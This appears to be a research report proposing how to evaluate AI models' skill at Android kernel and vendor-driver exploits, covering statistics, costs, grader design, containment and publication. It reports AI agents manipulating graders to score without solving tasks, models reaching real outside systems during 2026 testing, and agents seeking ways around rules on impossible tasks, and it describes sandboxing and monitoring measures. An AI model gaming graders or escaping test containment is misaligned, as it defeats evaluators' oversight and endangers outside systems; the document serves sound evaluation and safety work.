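Each bug's type and the code it comes from are fixed, so the test needs four groups of bugs: heap-level and page-level bugs from upstream code, and heap-level and page-level bugs from vendor drivers. Suppose the evaluator collects 20 for each group. The evaluator can test a model on the same bug with or without source code, and on a virtual machine or a phone. Each model first attacks all 80 bugs with source code on a virtual machine. It then attacks half of each group under each of the other three combinations of source access and machine. It makes three attempts at each bug under each combination.

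| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream or vendor code | Type of bug, kernel version, source access, machine | The cost of learning a driver's commands and memory management |
| Heap-level or page-level bug | Origin of the code, kernel version, source access, machine | How much heap work limits the model |
| Source or compiled code | The bug and the machine | The cost of working from compiled code |
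| Virtual machine or phone | The bug, kernel version and source access | The cost of slow restarts, poor debugging and real hardware |

The evaluator should pair each driver bug with an upstream bug that involves the same kind of programming error. Both bugs in a pair should require winning a race, or neither should. Otherwise a gap between the driver and upstream groups might only mean that one contained more races. The evaluator should test all the exploits on one version of the Android kernel, undoing fixes where necessary, so that they all face the same heap and mitigations. Every exploit should also start from an ordinary app. If apps can't open a driver, both exploits in the pair can start from the same more privileged process.

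Some comparisons will be imperfect. Upstream page-level bugs may be hard to find. A model may have memorized upstream source code during training, so removing the source could hurt its performance less on upstream bugs than on driver bugs. Some driver bugs also need a physical GPU and won't run on a virtual machine, so the 40 driver bugs will tend to be those that depend least on hardware. Testing ten more bugs that work only on phones would show how much this selection affects the results.

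With four models, this comes to about 2,500 attempts. Shehada and Qian spent about $27,200 on 38 full attempts at Android kernel exploits, or $715 each. At that price, the whole test would cost about $1.8 million in model fees.

### Separating ability from the target

A regression can separate a model's general skill from its skill on one kind of target:

log-odds of success = model ability − bug difficulty + target effect + (model × target) interaction

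or, for model m attacking bug b on target t,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θₘ − d_b + τₜ + δₘₜ

The log-odds are 0 when the chance of success, p, is 50%, and negative when it is lower. The target effect τ raises or lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. The interaction δ is one model's extra advantage or disadvantage on that target. The ability and difficulty terms are standard. *CWE-bench* (2026), for example, fits them to AI agents' results on 250 security tasks. Source access, machine and type of bug would each get its own effect and interaction.

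Suppose that model A exploits 50% of upstream bugs of average difficulty, that model B exploits 27%, and that moving to drivers lowers each model's log-odds of success by 1.5.

| | Upstream | Drivers, target effect only | Drivers, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 18% | 8% |
| Model B | 27% | 8% | 18% |

The target effect alone lowers both scores but leaves A ahead. The last column adds an interaction of −1 for A and +1 for B, which puts B ahead. An evaluator who had only the upstream scores would then be wrong about which model is more dangerous to phones.

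The size of the interaction relative to the differences in ability determines how far upstream scores can be trusted. If the interactions vary independently on the two targets, the correlation between models' true skill on upstream bugs and on drivers is

variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of interaction)

This is 0.5 if the interactions vary as much as ability does, and 0.8 if their variance is a quarter as large.

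Each bug belongs to only one target, so the measured difference between targets depends partly on which bugs the evaluator picked. The interaction between model and target depends less on this choice, because an unusually hard set of driver bugs lowers every model's score.

### Many bugs and few models

The obvious alternative is to give many models both tests and correlate their scores. The number of models needed to detect a correlation r, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

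n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

This gives about 29 models for r = 0.5 and about 10 for r = 0.8. Those samples are only large enough to show that the correlation isn't zero, which general ability would ensure anyway. Showing that a correlation of 0.9 is higher than the 0.7 typical of unrelated benchmarks would take about 25 models.

There may not be that many suitable models. In the May 2026 ExploitGym results, only two models exploited more than one kernel bug, and adding weak or old models would distort the correlation. Testing more bugs would make each model's score more accurate, but each model would still be a single data point.

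Every bug in the regression gives some evidence about whether the gap between two models differs between upstream and vendor driver bugs. With one attempt per bug, detecting the reversal in the table above would take about 60 bugs of each kind. With three attempts per bug, it would take about 40 of each, assuming that three attempts at one bug give as much evidence as one and a half attempts at different bugs.

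Repeat runs in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* suggest that this is a reasonable middle estimate. GPT-5.4 solved 8 to 13 of the 25 Linux tasks in each of five runs, and 21 at least once. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 23 at least once, so repeating a task was nearly as informative as trying a new one. On Windows, it solved only 7 different tasks in five runs instead of the expected 15, so repeating a task was much less informative.

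Detecting an interaction half as large would take about four times as many bugs, so the test could miss a modest reversal. The results would also apply only to the models tested, and evaluators would have to repeat at least part of the test for later generations.

With only four models, the choice of each one matters. Two should be strong models with similar scores on other hacking tests but clearly different upstream kernel scores. If the one with the higher kernel score also does better on drivers, the kernel score probably helps predict driver skill beyond what general ability predicts. The third should be middling. The fourth should exploit almost no upstream bugs, to test whether a low kernel score is good evidence of low driver skill.

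### Fair conditions

The bugs should be newer than every model's training data, since a model may otherwise reproduce published solutions. Collecting 40 recent driver bugs from public bulletins could take many months, so evaluators might ask chip makers for bugs they found and fixed themselves. Keeping the set private would let evaluators reuse it.

The models need the same instructions, source code, documents and tools, but a shared tool can still suit one model better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reliability of rankings from 22 agent benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means perfectly stable. Rankings of specific model-tool pairs scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1, because the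 benchmarks had tried too few tools. At least part of the driver test should therefore use two tools with every model.

Limits on time, money and turns each favour different models. *ExploitBench* reports that some models took about eight times as many turns as others within ExploitGym's two-hour limit, partly because some companies' servers are slower. ExploitBench limits turns instead. But a limit on turns alone would not account for the wait after each crash, which is one of the main drawbacks of working on a phone. The evaluator could limit turns but record the time and cost of every step, and report how many bugs each model had exploited after two hours, six hours and at the end.

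The experimenters should not prompt a model partway through an attempt. When ExploitBench added automatic reminders, GPT-5.5 gained at least a basic primitive from 22 bugs, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 bugs to 8, and many more of its runs ended early in technical failures.

The experiment should give partial credit for triggering the bug, gaining a primitive and gaining root. In ExploitBench, four of the nine models usually stopped after triggering the bug, and another four stopped once they had primitives inside V8's sandbox. Pass/fail scoring would have made the two groups look almost the same. A driver test shouldn't require the stages in a fixed order, because a page-level bug can let a model skip some of them. The evaluator should also record refusals separately from failures.

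### Graders that resist cheating

AI agents sometimes get high scores by manipulating the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to do this. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any task, and reported 219 flaws. The two most common major flaws were that the agent and the grader shared an environment, and that the grader accepted results the agent could have altered. None of the ten benchmarks tests kernel exploits, but both flaws would be serious in one that does.

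A successful kernel exploit gives the agent control of the whole machine, so the grader has to run outside it. Shehada and Qian tested each finished app on a fresh virtual phone containing a new secret for the app to retrieve. They told the agent only whether the app had passed and, if it had failed, a brief reason.

The evaluator also has to check that the exploit used the assigned bug. One way is to rerun the exploit on a kernel that is identical except that the bug is fixed, where it should fail. An AI judge could then review only the doubtful cases.

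A phone exploit may work only some of the time, so one run is a poor test. The evaluator could run each finished exploit ten times, count it as a success if it works at least once, and report its reliability separately. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of reliability, because an exploit that works in nine of them could have a true success rate from 60% to 98%.

Before any model takes the test, the experimenters should confirm that an agent that submits nothing scores zero, and people should try to cheat. The KEX-bench team ran 108 trial cases, including attempts to fool the graders, three times each on its Linux graders and got the right result every time. Leaving these checks until later is risky because repairs may not fix enough. In six of the ten benchmarks BenchJack was tried on, the number of tasks it could cheat on after one round of repairs was still more than half the original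 number. Wang, Li and colleagues found that repairs worked best when the original design kept the agent well separated from the grader.

### Running the phones safely

OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers of its unreleased models. By default, the test environment has no internet access and connects only to the model's own service. Testers check this before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They state the limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") and don't tell the model that access is impossible. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside those limits.

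Phones need further precautions because they have radios. They should have no SIM card and no real accounts, and should stay in a shielded enclosure that blocks mobile, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. A compromised phone could also attack the computer it is plugged into, so that computer needs the same isolation. Shehada and Qian gave each agent access to one phone, through a relay that accepted only a narrow set of commands.

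The evaluator should reinstall a phone's software after every attempt, since an exploit with root access could have changed almost anything on it. This is slow, and Shehada and Qian tested only nine of their 17 exploits on real phones because an operator had to reinstall the software and recover the phones by hand.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around the rules. But an expert may have to write an exploit to prove that a new bug is exploitable. Project Zero estimated three weeks for the Pixel 9's heap-level driver bug, and at that rate 20 bugs would take one person more than a year. For the hardest bugs, the evaluator may have to accept an expert's opinion and report results separately for those that at least one model exploited.

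### What to publish

The evaluator can safely publish the design, the scoring rules, the statistical code, and the number of attempts, successes and refusals for each model and group of bugs. The evaluator should keep the exploits, the inputs that trigger the bugs and the full transcripts private, and should withhold the list of bugs until the fixes have reached phones.

A public fix is a poor sign that phones are safe. In eight cases Shehada and Qian traced, an upstream fix took a median of 181 days to reach a Pixel. Only three of the 17 bugs their model exploited had appeared in Android's security bulletins.

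Secrecy makes the results harder to check. ExploitBench instead publishes its code and the transcripts of publicly available models, so others can repeat the work, but future models could also learn from that material. For drivers, an independent team could examine the private material under an agreement with the evaluator.

### Predictions to record in advance

Before running the experiment, the evaluator should write down which results would count for and against each kind of prediction. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but most importantly, nobody should change them after seeing the scores.

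| Kind of prediction | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Models clearly separated on upstream bugs are clearly separated in the same order on drivers | The two strong models change places, and the 95% interval for the interaction excludes zero |
| Level | A target effect estimated from three models predicts the fourth model's driver score to within 10 percentage points, whichever model is left out | The prediction misses by more than 10 points for two or more models |
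| Reassurance | The weak model fails every attempt at the 20 page-level driver bugs | The weak model exploits at least 4 of those 20 bugs on its first attempt |

If the weak model's true success rate on page-level driver bugs were 5%, it would exploit four or more of the 20 less than 2% of the time. Failing every attempt would be less conclusive, because after 60 failures its true rate could still be 5%, or 14% if repeated attempts at the same bug always end the same way.

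If the models' ranking changes, the other comparisons would help explain why. If it changes when the same upstream bugs are tested on a phone instead of a virtual machine, that would suggest the cause is debugging or slow testing. If it changes only with vendor bugs, even on a virtual machine, the cause would more likely be knowledge of drivers. If the ranking also differs between heap-level and page-level bugs in upstream code, the type of bug matters more than who wrote the code.

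### Cheaper evidence

A useful first experiment would give three models three attempts each at every bug in a private set of 20 patched driver bugs, half of them page-level. This would cost about $130,000 at Shehada and Qian's average. It couldn't rank two closely matched models, but a few successes by a model with almost no upstream exploits would be enough to show that a low upstream score doesn't rule out skill at driver exploits. Failure would be much weaker evidence, since a model that failed on all ten page-level bugs could still have a true success rate of 26% on such bugs.

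A public body could hold such a set. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that the US standards agency NIST announced in July 2026. Outside experts contribute test data that AI developers can't see, and NIST runs leading models on it. Chip makers could supply driver bugs on similar terms, with tighter security.

Existing experiments could also yield more:

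- OpenAI could publish the kernel part of its ExploitGym scores, which would require no new runs.
- Researchers could give Shehada and Qian's 38 Android bugs to a second model for about $27,000, and run the same bugs on an ordinary Linux machine to measure the effect of Android.
- Calif could have weaker models attack the Samsung TV driver that Codex exploited, and report the failures.

### What an assessor can report now

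Many assessors will have only kernelCTF results for some time. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions. The second figure is less certain because it also depends on which questions the benchmark happened to include. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 11% on ExploitGym's kernel bugs, and the 95% interval for similar upstream bugs under the same conditions is about 8% to 17%. That interval doesn't extend to vendor drivers, because none of ExploitGym's bugs come from them.

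An assessor can report the upstream score with its interval, the time limit, the tools, the mitigations and the number of refusals. If one model scores far higher than another, the assessor can say that it is probably also better at heap-level driver bugs, and label this as a judgement. A small difference in scores doesn't justify that judgement. The assessor shouldn't convert the score into a success rate on phones.

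For a model with a low score, the report could say: "We have not tested this model on vendor drivers. Its failures on upstream bugs do not show that it would fail on drivers, especially where a bug gives direct access to physical memory."
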